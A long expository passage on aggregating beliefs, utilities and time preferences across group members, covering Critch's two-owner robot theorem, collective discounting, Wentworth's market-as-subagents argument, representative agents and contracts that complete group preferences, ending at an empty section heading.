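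| | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sam | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Both partners think horse 3 has an even chance of winning, so they are indifferent between getting a dollar if it wins and getting a dollar if another horse wins. Because they agree on all the probabilities involved, the restricted condition requires the firm to be indifferent too. But if the partners pooled their information, they would know that horse 3 will win.

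The firm would get this right if it took geometric averages. It would multiply the partners' probabilities for each horse, take the square root and rescale the results to sum to one. Horses 1 and 2 would get 0% and horse 3 would get 100%. But if one member wrongly gave an outcome zero probability, the group would too.

According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), anyone who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition can see what each member has ruled out, and so could pool that information first. This deals with the horse race example, but it doesn't help when people interpret the same evidence differently, as Ruth and Sam may do with the railway.

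In another respect, the restriction may go too far. Suppose both partners could have rooms on the north side, and Sam now gives the south side 85% while Ruth still gives it 90%. Both expect to gain for the same reason, but the restricted condition doesn't apply because their probabilities differ. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a condition that covers this case. Every member must prefer the change, and some single set of beliefs must be able to justify that preference for all of them. Any probability above 5/6 would justify two rooms on the north side. The original plan requires a probability of at least 5/6 for Ruth and at most 1/6 for Sam, so no shared belief could justify it. The idea is that trade based on different tastes is fine because tastes can't be mistaken, but trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is wrong.

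Shared beliefs are harder to check for when people hold a range of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians whose agreement is spurious even though they have the same range. The same could happen to Ruth and Sam if both thought the probability for the south side lay anywhere from 10% to 90%, and each relied on the end that favoured their own room. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reports a 2016 result that if a group uses ranges and adopts a weaker Pareto condition, its beliefs must lie within the span of its members' beliefs. The firm's probability for the south side could then not fall outside 10% to 90%.

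### An AI with two owners

If two people have to decide together whether to buy something, their unanimous preferences matter even if they are spurious. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) asks what two owners with different beliefs would want from a machine that acts for both.

In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both would choose this second policy.

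A robot that maximizes a sum of the owners' utilities with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. With equal weights, it splits the cake whatever the colour, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. If one owner's weight is more than twice the other's, that owner always gets everything. If it is exactly twice the other's, the two divisions tie, and Critch finds that no way of breaking the ties gives both owners 27.

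His theorem describes every policy that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other. At each step the robot must judge how good an action is for each owner by that owner's own beliefs, and it must weight each owner by

starting weight × the probability that the owner gave to what the robot has observed.

At the start, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, each calculated with that owner's probabilities. Alice gave red a 90% chance and Bob gave it 10%, so the utility of what happens after the robot sees red is multiplied by 0.9 in Alice's total and by 0.1 in Bob's. If the robot does see red, it must keep those factors to choose the action that is best for the original sum.

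Suppose two owners start with equal weights and give some event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. If it happens, the weights change as follows.

| | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to the event | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| New weight | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If the event doesn't happen, the products are 0.05 and 0.35, and the second owner has 87.5% of the weight. This calculation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. If the event does happen, and a second event of the same kind also happens, the first owner has 90% of the weight. After a third, the first owner has about 96%. If the owners have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

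A group that follows Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler also comes to trust the better predictor more. If it starts with an equal mixture of the members' probabilities and updates by Bayes' rule, then after the event in the table it will give the first member's beliefs a weight of three quarters. But its weights on the members' utilities do not change. In Critch's scheme, the owner who predicts well also gets more of what she wants, although predicting well does not make her more deserving.

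The robot is coherent if we treat it as a single agent that thinks a hidden coin toss has determined both how the world works and what is worth pursuing. Depending on the toss, either Alice's beliefs are true and her utility is the right one, or Bob's are. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out because it assumes that an outcome has the same value in every state of the world. An observer who saw only the cakes would see the robot favor Alice one day and Bob the next, for no reason that either of them cares about. The robot's behavior makes sense once we include the current weights, which are a hidden state.

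The cake policy is also a case of spurious unanimity. It produces a total utility of 30 whichever colour comes up, compared with 40 if the robot splits the cake. Alice prefers the bet only if she thinks the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if he thinks it is below 1/3. No single probability would lead both of them to prefer the bet, so the policy fails the no-betting test. If the colours are in fact equally likely, each owner gives up a certain 20 for an expected 15.

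Critch would have to reply that he is asking a different question, namely what two parties will sign, and people evaluate a contract by their own beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives examples of shared systems: office software for a team, household robots for a family and a security system for several companies or nations. If a shared system is unattractive, each party may build its own, and between nations this could become an arms race that leaves less time for safety. That is a good reason to care about what the owners want beforehand, but not to think they will be better off. An adviser to both owners should probably urge them to compare evidence before they bet.

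The theorem assumes that they have done so, and that each owner knows what the other believes and no longer wants to revise their own view. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should change her beliefs or bargain for the information. Critch lists other gaps. The theorem does not make the deal fair or even acceptable to Bob, because "Maximize Alice's utility and ignore Bob" is a Pareto-optimal policy. The owners may also lie about their beliefs and utilities to get a better deal.

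Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind and placed it on a simulated frozen lake, a grid with two goals. The first owner wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes its moves always succeed. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move fails with probability 0.2.

When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed towards goal 2. Each successful move slightly favoured the first owner's view over the second's. After eight moves, the ratio of the second owner's weight to the first's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. When the lake was slippery, the first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so that owner's weight dropped to zero and could never recover.

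Desai and colleagues also estimated how well the losing owner would expect to do at each position, by simulating the rest of the journey 100 times under that owner's beliefs. On the lake where moves always succeeded, the second owner would have remained hopeful until the agent turned, then expected much less and had a motive to pull out. The experiment covers only two journeys on one grid with simulated owners, so it illustrates the theorem more than it tests whether people would accept the results. It does show that one party's share of control can vanish after a single surprise, which a contract for a shared AI would have to withstand.

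### Patience

Members can agree about every probability and still value the future differently. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of benefit a period from now. Suppose Ruth's factor is 0.9 a year and Sam's is 0.5. A unit in two years is worth 0.9² = 0.81 today to Ruth and 0.5² = 0.25 to Sam. Each is consistent over time, because every extra year of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by the same factor.

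The firm plans to improve an office that the partners share, so both get the same benefits. If it averages their valuations, a unit of benefit next year is worth 0.70 and one in two years is worth 0.53. It can have a small improvement worth 10, or wait a year longer for a bigger one worth 13.5.

| | Ruth | Sam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13.5 next year | 12.15 | 6.75 | 9.45 |
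| 10 next year | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 13.5 in two years | 10.94 | 3.38 | 7.16 |

The firm takes 10 now over 13.5 next year. When the same choice is a year away, it plans to wait for the 13.5, but once the year has passed it takes the 10. Ruth would wait in both cases and Sam in neither, so only the firm reverses its choice.

A builder can profit from this. Suppose the firm has booked the small improvement for next year. It would pay a fee worth 0.1 to exchange it for the big one the year after. When next year comes, it would pay another fee, worth 0.5, to have the small one immediately. It ends up with the improvement it had first booked, but has paid two fees. If the partners foresaw the second exchange, they would refuse the first, but then they could not carry out the plan the firm prefers unless they found a way to commit to it.

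The reversal occurs because Sam has less influence on the average for years further in the future. The firm values next year at 70% of this year and the year after at 76% of next year. For distant years, the ratio between one year and the previous one approaches Ruth's 90%. Economists call this pattern present bias.

Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that other formulas would not avoid the problem. If people all consume the same stream of benefits but differ at all in their time preferences, every Pareto-efficient method of combining their utility functions is either dictatorial or inconsistent over time. Jackson and Yariv, in *Collective Time Preferences*, add that this holds even if members value each moment's consumption identically. They draw the same conclusion about a single decision maker who contains several "personalities".

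The 2015 paper also proves that non-dictatorial voting over such streams is intransitive. Suppose Tom returns from retirement with a discount factor of 0.1, and the three partners vote on the following streams.

| | Ruth (0.9) | Sam (0.5) | Tom (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 now and 24 in two years | 22.44 | 9 | 3.24 |
| B: 24 next year | 21.6 | 12 | 2.4 |
| C: 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The partners rank these streams just as they ranked the three offices, so their majorities again form a Condorcet cycle. Ordering the partners by patience, from Ruth to Tom, does not prevent a cycle, because the most and least patient partners can agree with each other and disagree with the one in the middle, as Ruth and Tom do about A and B.

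### Fixing the weights at one date

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, accept the mathematics but argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines two separate requirements. Three properties are involved:

- *Time consistency.* If the group prefers one plan to another today, it will still prefer the rest of that plan tomorrow.
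- *Time invariance.* The group ranks future streams in the same way at every date, counting from that date.
- *Stationarity.* At any one date, the group's ranking of two streams stays the same if both are put off by a period.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A group that takes account of its members' different discount factors cannot be stationary, as the table of improvements shows, so it must give up time invariance or time consistency. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance and conclude that the group is inconsistent. A group that gives up time invariance can stay consistent.

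To do so, it must set each member's weight, after a given number of periods, in proportion to

starting weight × discount factor^(periods elapsed).

If Ruth and Sam start with equal weights, their weights after a year are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, so Ruth has about 64% of the weight and Sam 36%. With those weights, the firm values a payoff one year later at 0.76 times its amount. Waiting for 13.5 is then worth about 10.2, which is more than 10, so the firm carries out its plan.

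This is Critch's rule in another form. If we read Sam's discount factor as the probability he gives to another year arriving, each year that arrives counts against his prediction. The effect is just as severe, with Ruth holding about 95% of the weight after five years and more than 99% after ten.

Sam seems to be losing influence, but Millner and Heal show that we can describe the same choices with weights fixed at the start of the plan, if we measure each partner's utility over the whole period since then. Sam cared little about his later years from the start, and he got less of what he wanted in those years in exchange for more of it early on.

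People with constant discount factors satisfy all three properties, so their own choices cannot settle which one a group should keep. Millner and Heal use the example of twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives them equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A time-consistent planner lets the resulting difference stand. A time-invariant planner who returns after ten years ignores the past and gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada so that their holdings are equal again. Most people would find that unfair to Bertha.

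The intuition is strong, partly because the twins can divide their money and go their separate ways. Ruth and Sam, however, share one office. In ten years, Sam will still have to live with whatever the firm chooses, and the improvements meant to compensate him may have worn out. Like the losing owner of the robot, he will have a motive to reopen the agreement.

There is some evidence that real groups keep to such arrangements. Millner and Heal cite a study of household spending in which Adams and colleagues (2014) rejected the model with one common discount factor and fixed weights, but found considerable support for one in which the weights shift over time. The laboratory evidence is less clear. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, an earlier version of their paper, Jackson and Yariv (2011) report that three quarters of the subjects who chose on behalf of a group showed present bias and fewer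 than 2% were consistent over time. But according to Millner and Heal, subjects in the experiments as published in 2014 made only one-off choices, such as between 105 now and 160 next period, and between 105 next period and 160 the period after. Subjects who reverse their choice between those pairs violate stationarity, but to test whether they are consistent over time, the researchers would have had to let a period pass and ask them again.

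Fixing the weights at one date also requires a date that everyone accepts. The twins can use the day of the inheritance, and the owners of a robot can use the day they switch it on. A nation that discovers a large oil field has no such day, because many of the people affected are not yet born. Millner and Heal expect each generation to decide how much oil to extract by weighing the opinions of the people alive at the time. In that case, time invariance is a realistic description, even if it isn't an ideal, and every generation that inherits a plan to save oil for later can revise it.

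## Why a market of utility maximizers can lack complete preferences

Each trader in a market owns some goods and trades them only for something he or she likes at least as well. Nobody counts votes or adds up utilities. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that nobody can exploit such a group, even though no utility function describes what it does.

His argument starts with an outsider offering a trade to a market. The market accepts if the traders can share out the new goods, and rearrange their own, so that none of them ends up worse off. If every arrangement would hurt somebody, that person refuses and the trade fails. A market is therefore a veto committee, the same kind of group that Weymark's theorem picks out. Its vetoes are easy to miss because traders who care only about their own goods don't object to what happens to anyone else's.

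An outsider deals with the market's total stock of goods, but the market's response also depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. This distribution is a hidden state in Wentworth's sense. It may be public knowledge, but the market cannot choose it as it chooses between goods. If a proposal only moves wealth from one trader to another, the trader who would lose wealth vetoes it. So once the traders have made every exchange that benefits them both, the market never prefers one distribution of the same goods to another.

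### Same stocks, opposite answers

Suppose a market consists of two traders, Alice and Bob, who own peppers and mushrooms. If a trader has p peppers and m mushrooms, the utilities are

Alice: 2 ln p + ln m

Bob: ln p + 2 ln m

where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra pepper or mushroom adds less than the one before. One more pepper adds about 2/p to Alice's utility, and one more mushroom adds about 1/m. A pepper is therefore worth 2m/p mushrooms to her. The same calculation for Bob gives m/(2p). When the two figures are equal, Alice and Bob have no reason to trade with each other, and the common figure is the market price.

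Here are two ways for them to hold 300 peppers and 300 mushrooms.

| | Alice | Bob | Price of a pepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is richer | 240 peppers, 150 mushrooms | 60 peppers, 150 mushrooms | 1.25 mushrooms |
| Bob is richer | 150 peppers, 60 mushrooms | 150 peppers, 240 mushrooms | 0.8 mushrooms |

An outsider now offers the market one pepper for one mushroom. When Alice is richer, the market accepts, because both traders then value a pepper more than a mushroom. When Bob is richer, it refuses, but would accept the opposite swap.

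No redistribution of goods between the two traders would make the refused offer acceptable to both. At a price of 0.8, the market's stock is worth 540 mushrooms, and the swap would reduce this to 539.8. Each trader already holds the best combination of goods their wealth can buy at that price, so anything they like at least as well costs at least as much. Leaving both traders at least as well off would therefore take goods worth at least 540 mushrooms.

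Sometimes rearranging goods between the traders makes an offer acceptable. Suppose the outsider offers 40 peppers for 40 mushrooms when Alice is richer. Neither trader would take the whole deal alone, because each extra pepper is worth less to them than the last. But both gain if Alice trades 30 mushrooms for 30 peppers and Bob trades 10 for 10. They could also split the deal slightly differently, so even an accepted trade does not fully determine who owns what afterwards.

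A windfall can produce either state, depending on who receives it. Suppose Alice and Bob start with 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms each, and another 100 of each arrive before they trade. If the windfall goes to Alice, she has 200 of each and Bob has 100. At the market price, she buys 40 peppers from him for 50 mushrooms, which produces the first row of the table. If the windfall goes to Bob, Alice buys 50 peppers for 40 mushrooms, which produces the second row. The total goods are the same in both cases, but the market accepts the outsider's swap in one and rejects it in the other.

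These answers no longer look contradictory if we treat the two rows as different states, but the market cannot rank those states. Suppose someone offers to move the market from the first row to the second and adds a pepper. Alice refuses because she would lose 90 mushrooms and at least 89 peppers. Bob refuses the reverse move for the same reason, even with an extra pepper. By the sweetening test, the market has a preference gap.

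The gap in the market's preferences is limited, because enough extra peppers and mushrooms would overcome the vetoes. With 90 more of each, Alice could keep everything she has in the first row while Bob received everything he has in the second.

On the podcast AXRP, in episode 15 (2022), Wentworth said he had hoped to model a financial market as an expected-utility maximizer because this would make its behaviour easier to predict. He said the obstacle was that the usual coherence theorems assume a system's preferences don't depend on how it reached its present state. Alice and Bob's market violates this assumption, since its preferences depend on where the windfall went.

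### How many vetoes a ranking needs

*Why Subagents?* explains the general pattern with a two-member committee ordering pizza. Both members must agree to any change in the order. One prefers pizzas with pepperoni to pizzas without it, whatever else is on them, and the other feels the same about mushrooms. The committee will switch from plain cheese to either topping, and from either topping to both. But it won't exchange a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse.

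The committee has a preference gap between the two single-topping pizzas, so one utility function cannot describe its preferences. Two utility functions can describe them if the committee rejects any change that lowers either one.

Wentworth's claim is that a veto committee can represent any preferences without cycles. If the number of options is finite, we can construct the committee by listing every complete ranking that agrees with all the preferences the group does have. For the pizzas there are two such rankings, from worst to best:

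- plain, mushrooms, pepperoni, both
- plain, pepperoni, mushrooms, both

We then give each ranking to an imaginary member. The members agree about every pair that the group ranks and disagree about every pair that it doesn't.

This method often uses more members than necessary. The smallest number that works is called the order dimension of the preferences. A complete ranking has order dimension one, and the pizza committee's preferences have order dimension two.

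If we add olives, and the group prefers one pizza to another only when the first has all the second's toppings and at least one more, the order dimension is three. The group doesn't rank a pizza with only pepperoni against one with mushrooms and olives, so some member must prefer the pepperoni pizza. Likewise, some member must prefer a pizza with only mushrooms to one with pepperoni and olives.

The veto-holders for pepperoni and mushrooms cannot be the same person, because her preferences would form a cycle. She would prefer pepperoni alone to mushrooms and olives, which she must like at least as much as mushrooms alone. She would also prefer mushrooms alone to pepperoni and olives, which she must like at least as much as pepperoni alone. Each topping therefore needs its own veto-holder, and three are enough for three toppings. With ten toppings, ten veto-holders can represent the group's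 preferences over all 1,024 possible pizzas.

The order dimension of a group's preferences can differ from the number of members. Ten people with identical rankings form a veto committee whose preferences have an order dimension of one. The single traveller who was torn between Austin and Boston can be represented by two veto-holders, but this is not evidence that her mind contains two agents. Wentworth suggests that people may be made up of negotiating subagents, which is a hypothesis about how minds work that the representation alone cannot confirm.

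### Why the market cannot be pumped

Although the market makes opposite choices at different times, no outsider can lead it through a series of accepted trades that leaves Alice and Bob with their original goods minus a payment. That outcome would make at least one of them worse off. But each of them vetoes any trade that would lower their own utility, so no series of accepted trades can leave either one worse off than at the start.

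The outsider cannot even reduce the total stock of one good without adding to the other. Suppose the market started from the first row of the table and ended with 299 peppers and 300 mushrooms, with both traders at least as well off as before. Alice and Bob could then have divided their original goods the same way themselves and had a pepper left over, which would have made one of them better off without making the other worse off. But in the first row they have already made every exchange that benefits them both, so this is impossible.

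The proof assumes that the traders' utilities stay fixed and that they understand what they are accepting. It shows that the market avoids losses, but not that it takes every available gain. In a 2023 follow-up, *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth withdrew his earlier view that such a market can avoid following a dominated strategy.

### When compensation is only hypothetical

A government that judges policies by total gains and losses lacks the market's protection against reversing its own choices. Economists often assess a policy by asking whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do pay. This is the Kaldor–Hicks test. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change can pass this test and that, once it is made, changing back can pass too. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* notes that lawyers and philosophers have used such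 reversals to question benefit–cost analysis.

Alice and Bob's market can illustrate a reversal. Suppose a policy would replace the first situation below with the second. In each, the traders have already made every exchange that benefits them both.

| | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 240 peppers, 150 mushrooms | 60 peppers, 150 mushrooms | 300 peppers, 300 mushrooms |
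| With the policy | 160 peppers, 60 mushrooms | 152 peppers, 228 mushrooms | 312 peppers, 288 mushrooms |

The policy passes the test because Alice and Bob could divide its totals so that Bob has what he had before and Alice has 252 peppers and 138 mushrooms, which she prefers to her original holdings. Once the policy is in force, however, repealing it also passes, because they could divide the old totals so that Alice keeps her 160 peppers and 60 mushrooms and Bob has 140 peppers and 240 mushrooms, which he prefers to what the policy gave him.

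A government that followed the test could therefore pay to introduce the policy, pay to repeal it and end up where it began. The market would not do this, because its traders ask for actual compensation. Starting from the first row, it would give up 12 mushrooms for the 12 extra peppers if Alice made the swap, but it would not move to the second row, where Alice is much poorer. Interfluidity's *Welfare economics* draws a similar conclusion about economies that produce more of one good and less of another. Unless we compare how much goods are worth to different people, we can say that such an economy has grown only if the winners actually compensate the losers and everyone consents to the result.

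Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes the test and reversing it does not. This prevents a direct reversal, but Gorman's *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics* (1955) showed that the stricter criterion is not transitive either, so applying it consistently could still lead to inconsistent judgments. Gorman related this problem to Arrow's theorem.

### When one consumer can stand for everybody

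Economists have long asked when a market behaves like a single consumer. A representative agent is an imagined utility maximizer whose choices match those of the whole market. In the classic version, its preferences must not depend on how income is divided among consumers, so total demand depends only on prices and total income.

William Gorman found the exact condition in the 1950s, building on work that goes back to Giovanni Antonelli in 1886. An Engel curve shows how much of a good someone buys at each level of income. As Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) put the condition, everyone's Engel curves must be straight lines with a common slope, meaning that an extra dollar leads to the same purchases whoever receives it. Moving a dollar from one person to another then leaves total demand unchanged.

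Alice and Bob fail Gorman's condition because, at any price, Alice spends two thirds of an extra dollar on peppers and Bob spends one third. Each has homothetic preferences, which means doubling their income doubles their purchases of everything. Consumers with identical homothetic preferences satisfy the condition, but, as *Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices* (2026) points out, consumers whose homothetic preferences differ need not reduce to a representative consumer.

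People with different tastes can also satisfy the condition. Suppose one person always buys ten loaves of bread, another always buys five, and both spend the rest of their money on fuel. As long as both can afford their bread, each would spend an extra dollar on fuel. But such cases are special. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev think it fair to say that Gorman's representative almost never exists (*The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, 2024).

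A representative is even rarer under a stricter definition. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, require the representative's utility to be a weighted average of the utilities of the people it represents. They find that such a representative exists only if each person's utility is linear in what they receive. A hundredth pepper would have to add as much utility as the first, which rules out both Alice and Bob.

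Edmund Eisenberg proved in 1961 that if each person's share of total income is fixed, any group with homothetic preferences behaves like a single consumer, however much their tastes differ. This consumer's preferences can depend on the income shares. Its utility for a stock of goods is the highest weighted product of the members' utilities that any division of the goods can give, with their income shares as the weights. This is a weighted version of the product that Nash used for bargaining.

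For Alice and Bob, finding the aggregate consumer takes one line of arithmetic. In the first row of the original table, Alice has two thirds of the wealth. The share of total spending that goes on peppers is

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

A representative consumer with utility 5 ln p + 4 ln m spends money in the same proportions as the market. If Bob has two thirds of the wealth instead, the representative's utility is 4 ln p + 5 ln m. Both representatives have complete and transitive preferences, but they disagree about the outsider's one-for-one swap.

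In an ordinary market, each agent's share of the wealth can change with prices. In the first row, Alice owns 80% of the peppers and half of the mushrooms, so her share falls if peppers become cheaper. Someone would have to take goods from Bob to restore it, and Bob would object.

Even when a representative matches the market's choices, its utility may not reflect how well off the members are. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev describe an economy that spends a third of its total income of 3 on one good and the rest on another. A tariff raises the price of the first good from 1 to 32 and lowers the price of the second from 64 to 32. If everyone has the same tastes, the change is as bad for them as losing half their income.

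The same total demand could come from two people who each want only one good. The one who wants the second good has an income of 2, which now buys twice as much, so she gains the equivalent of 2. The other has an income of 1 and loses the equivalent of 31/32. Together they gain 33/32 by Sandomirskiy and Ushchev's formula, although their paper prints 63/32. An observer who knew only the total demand could not tell whether the tariff had helped or harmed consumers overall.

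There is an even sharper conflict in Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, which retells an example by Michael Jerison. Two people have fixed shares of total income, and a representative makes the same choices as they do together. Yet the representative prefers one situation to another while both of them prefer the second. This cannot happen to Alice and Bob while their shares are fixed. The logarithm of their representative's utility at any prices is, apart from a constant, a weighted average of the logarithms of what each of them achieves, so it rises whenever both of theirs do. (These utilities are the versions that double when someone's goods double.)

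### How irregular a market can be

The best-known negative result is the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, after the economists who developed it in the 1970s. It concerns traders who start with goods of their own. Their excess demand is what they want to hold at given prices minus what they already have. Kirman lists three properties that the market's excess demand inherits from that of individual traders:

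- It changes continuously as prices change.
- The value of what the traders want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Gérard Debreu showed in 1974 that these three properties are the only ones a market's excess demand must have. For any pattern of excess demand with these properties, and any positive minimum price, however small, there is a set of textbook consumers whose trades add up to exactly that pattern at prices above the minimum. Sonnenschein's *Market Excess Demand Functions* (1972) had already shown that any polynomial can be the excess demand for one good over part of the range of prices.

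One rule a market can break is that someone who chooses x when y is available won't choose y when x is available. A textbook consumer with a unique best choice always obeys this rule. As in Alice and Bob's case, a market can break it because a change in prices makes the owners of some goods richer and the owners of others poorer, and the two groups spend their money differently.

Making the traders more alike doesn't remove the problem. Kirman reports that Rolf Mantel extended the theorem to homothetic preferences in 1976, and that Kirman himself and Karl-Josef Koch extended it in 1986 to people with identical preferences and almost identical incomes. The second result is consistent with Gorman's condition, because people with identical preferences may still have curved Engel curves. Richer people then spend an extra dollar differently from poorer ones, even though they would spend alike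 at the same income.

The theorem shows how irregular a market can be, but the consumers who generate a strange pattern have to be chosen for that purpose, so it doesn't show how irregular markets usually are. Kirman describes work by Werner Hildenbrand in which a particular distribution of income guarantees that demand for each good falls as its price rises, though Kirman considers that distribution unrealistic. The theorem also applies only to prices above some minimum, and *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (2025) shows that it does not extend in the obvious way to all positive prices. Kirman knew of an earlier objection of this kind and thought his main point still held.

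### No representative agent, or no complete ranking

A market can lack a utility function in Wentworth's sense and still have what economists call a representative agent, or the reverse, though *Why Subagents?* treats the two failures as the same. A representative agent exists if one consumer's choices could match the market's total demand. For the market to have a utility function in Wentworth's sense, it must rank every pair of full states, including who owns what.

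Suppose Alice and Bob both have the utility ln p + ln m. They now satisfy Gorman's condition, so the market has a representative agent with the same utility, however their wealth is divided. The market ranks all total stocks by the number of peppers multiplied by the number of mushrooms. It accepts any outside trade that raises this product, because Alice and Bob can then share the new stock in the same proportions as the old one and both gain. But the market still has a preference gap between ways of dividing the same stock. If Alice has 200 of each good and Bob has 100, she will veto swapping their holdings, and he would veto swapping them back.

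If Alice and Bob have their original tastes and a town council ranks every distribution by a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, the council's ranking is complete. But if the council chooses the town's policies and lets Alice and Bob keep and spend their own money, the town's total demand still depends on which of them is richer. So the town can have a complete ranking of distributions without having a representative agent in Gorman's sense.

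If the council could also move money between Alice and Bob to maximize its weighted sum, the town would have both. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev point to work since the 1950s showing that, under mild conditions, a household that redistributes income in this way behaves like a single agent. So differing tastes alone don't prevent Alice and Bob's market from acting as one consumer. The market has preference gaps, even when their tastes are identical, because nobody can move wealth between them without their consent.

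## Whether contracts between members complete the group's preferences

Alice and Bob's market has preference gaps because each trader vetoes any change that leaves him or her worse off. But they could agree in advance to give up some vetoes, and both might gain. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection to Wentworth's 2019 market argument.

### Two refusals that cost both traders

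Suppose an outsider makes two offers. The first takes one pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms. The second gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have two more peppers and Bob would have what he started with. She could then give him one of the peppers, and each would have gained a pepper.

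Wentworth had accepted that a market may pass up certain gains like this one. Soares replied that capable traders wouldn't, because they want the goods. They would make side payments, and if they had no way to do so, they would try hard to create one.

Soares also described a case in which Alice and Bob can't pay each other. A coin toss decides which of two offers they receive. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If they wait for the toss, whoever would lose the dollar vetoes the offer. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each has an even chance of gaining $1,000,000 or losing $1.

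Soares also thought Wentworth had described the options too coarsely. A group's preferences should range over who gets what, so "Alice gains 100 peppers" and "Bob gains 100 peppers" are different outcomes, and the group may value them differently. Wentworth answered that the vetoes leave preference gaps between those outcomes too. He also asked how the traders would divide the gains from a deal, since their utilities have no common scale. Soares granted that utilities alone can't settle this and that the traders also need a shared idea of what is fair, perhaps one based on Nash's bargaining solution.

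A contract can even remove the hidden state that made Alice and Bob's market look inconsistent. Suppose a coin toss decides which of them gets the earlier windfall of 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, and they agree beforehand to split it. After trading, Alice has 200 peppers and 100 mushrooms and Bob has the reverse, whoever wins the toss. Each has a utility of 15.20, compared with an average of 15.04 if the winner keeps everything, so both want the agreement. Under it, a pepper always trades for one mushroom, so the market responds to an outsider's offer in the same way whoever wins.

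### Waiving vetoes over pizza

Soares's objection persuaded Wentworth. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell imagine ordering a pizza together, with these utilities:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David replace one pizza with another only if both prefer the new one. Both would switch from mushroom to pepperoni, but John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The group therefore prefers pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank either against anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness.

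Suppose that on half of all evenings they start with mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. They can decide in advance which vetoes to keep.

| Agreement | Pizzas they end up with | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both vetoes | half mushroom, half anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Only John waives | all anchovy | 3 | 1 |
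| Only David waives | half mushroom, half pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both waive | half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |

Both do better if they waive their vetoes. They eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. The group now has a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

The terms have to fit how often each offer comes. If evenings that start with anchovy are twice as common as the others, David averages 7/3 whether or not they both waive their vetoes, so he has no reason to sign. If he has to waive his veto only half the time, he gains by signing. They still eat anchovy on two thirds of evenings, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on the rest, which raises David's average from 7/3 to 8/3 and John's from 4/3 to 5/3.

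Wentworth and Lorell argue that contracts between members can complete any strongly incomplete preferences. The members can always choose probabilities that keep the unranked option as likely as before and shift some probability from the worse option to the better one. They can therefore improve their contract as long as the group's preferences remain strongly incomplete. A group with no improvements left must act like a utility maximizer, though its members still have to bargain over which utility function it maximizes.

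Each man gains on average, but not every evening. When they start with mushroom, John ends up with anchovy, which he likes less. When they start with anchovy, David has to give it up for pepperoni. Each man therefore has a motive to break the contract when it is his turn to give way, so the contract needs something to enforce it.

Wentworth and Lorell also ask economists who think most real markets have no representative agent, "why ain't you rich yet?" A broker who arranged the missing contracts could charge for the service. One possible answer is that the contracts cost more to arrange than they are worth.

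### What can stop a deal

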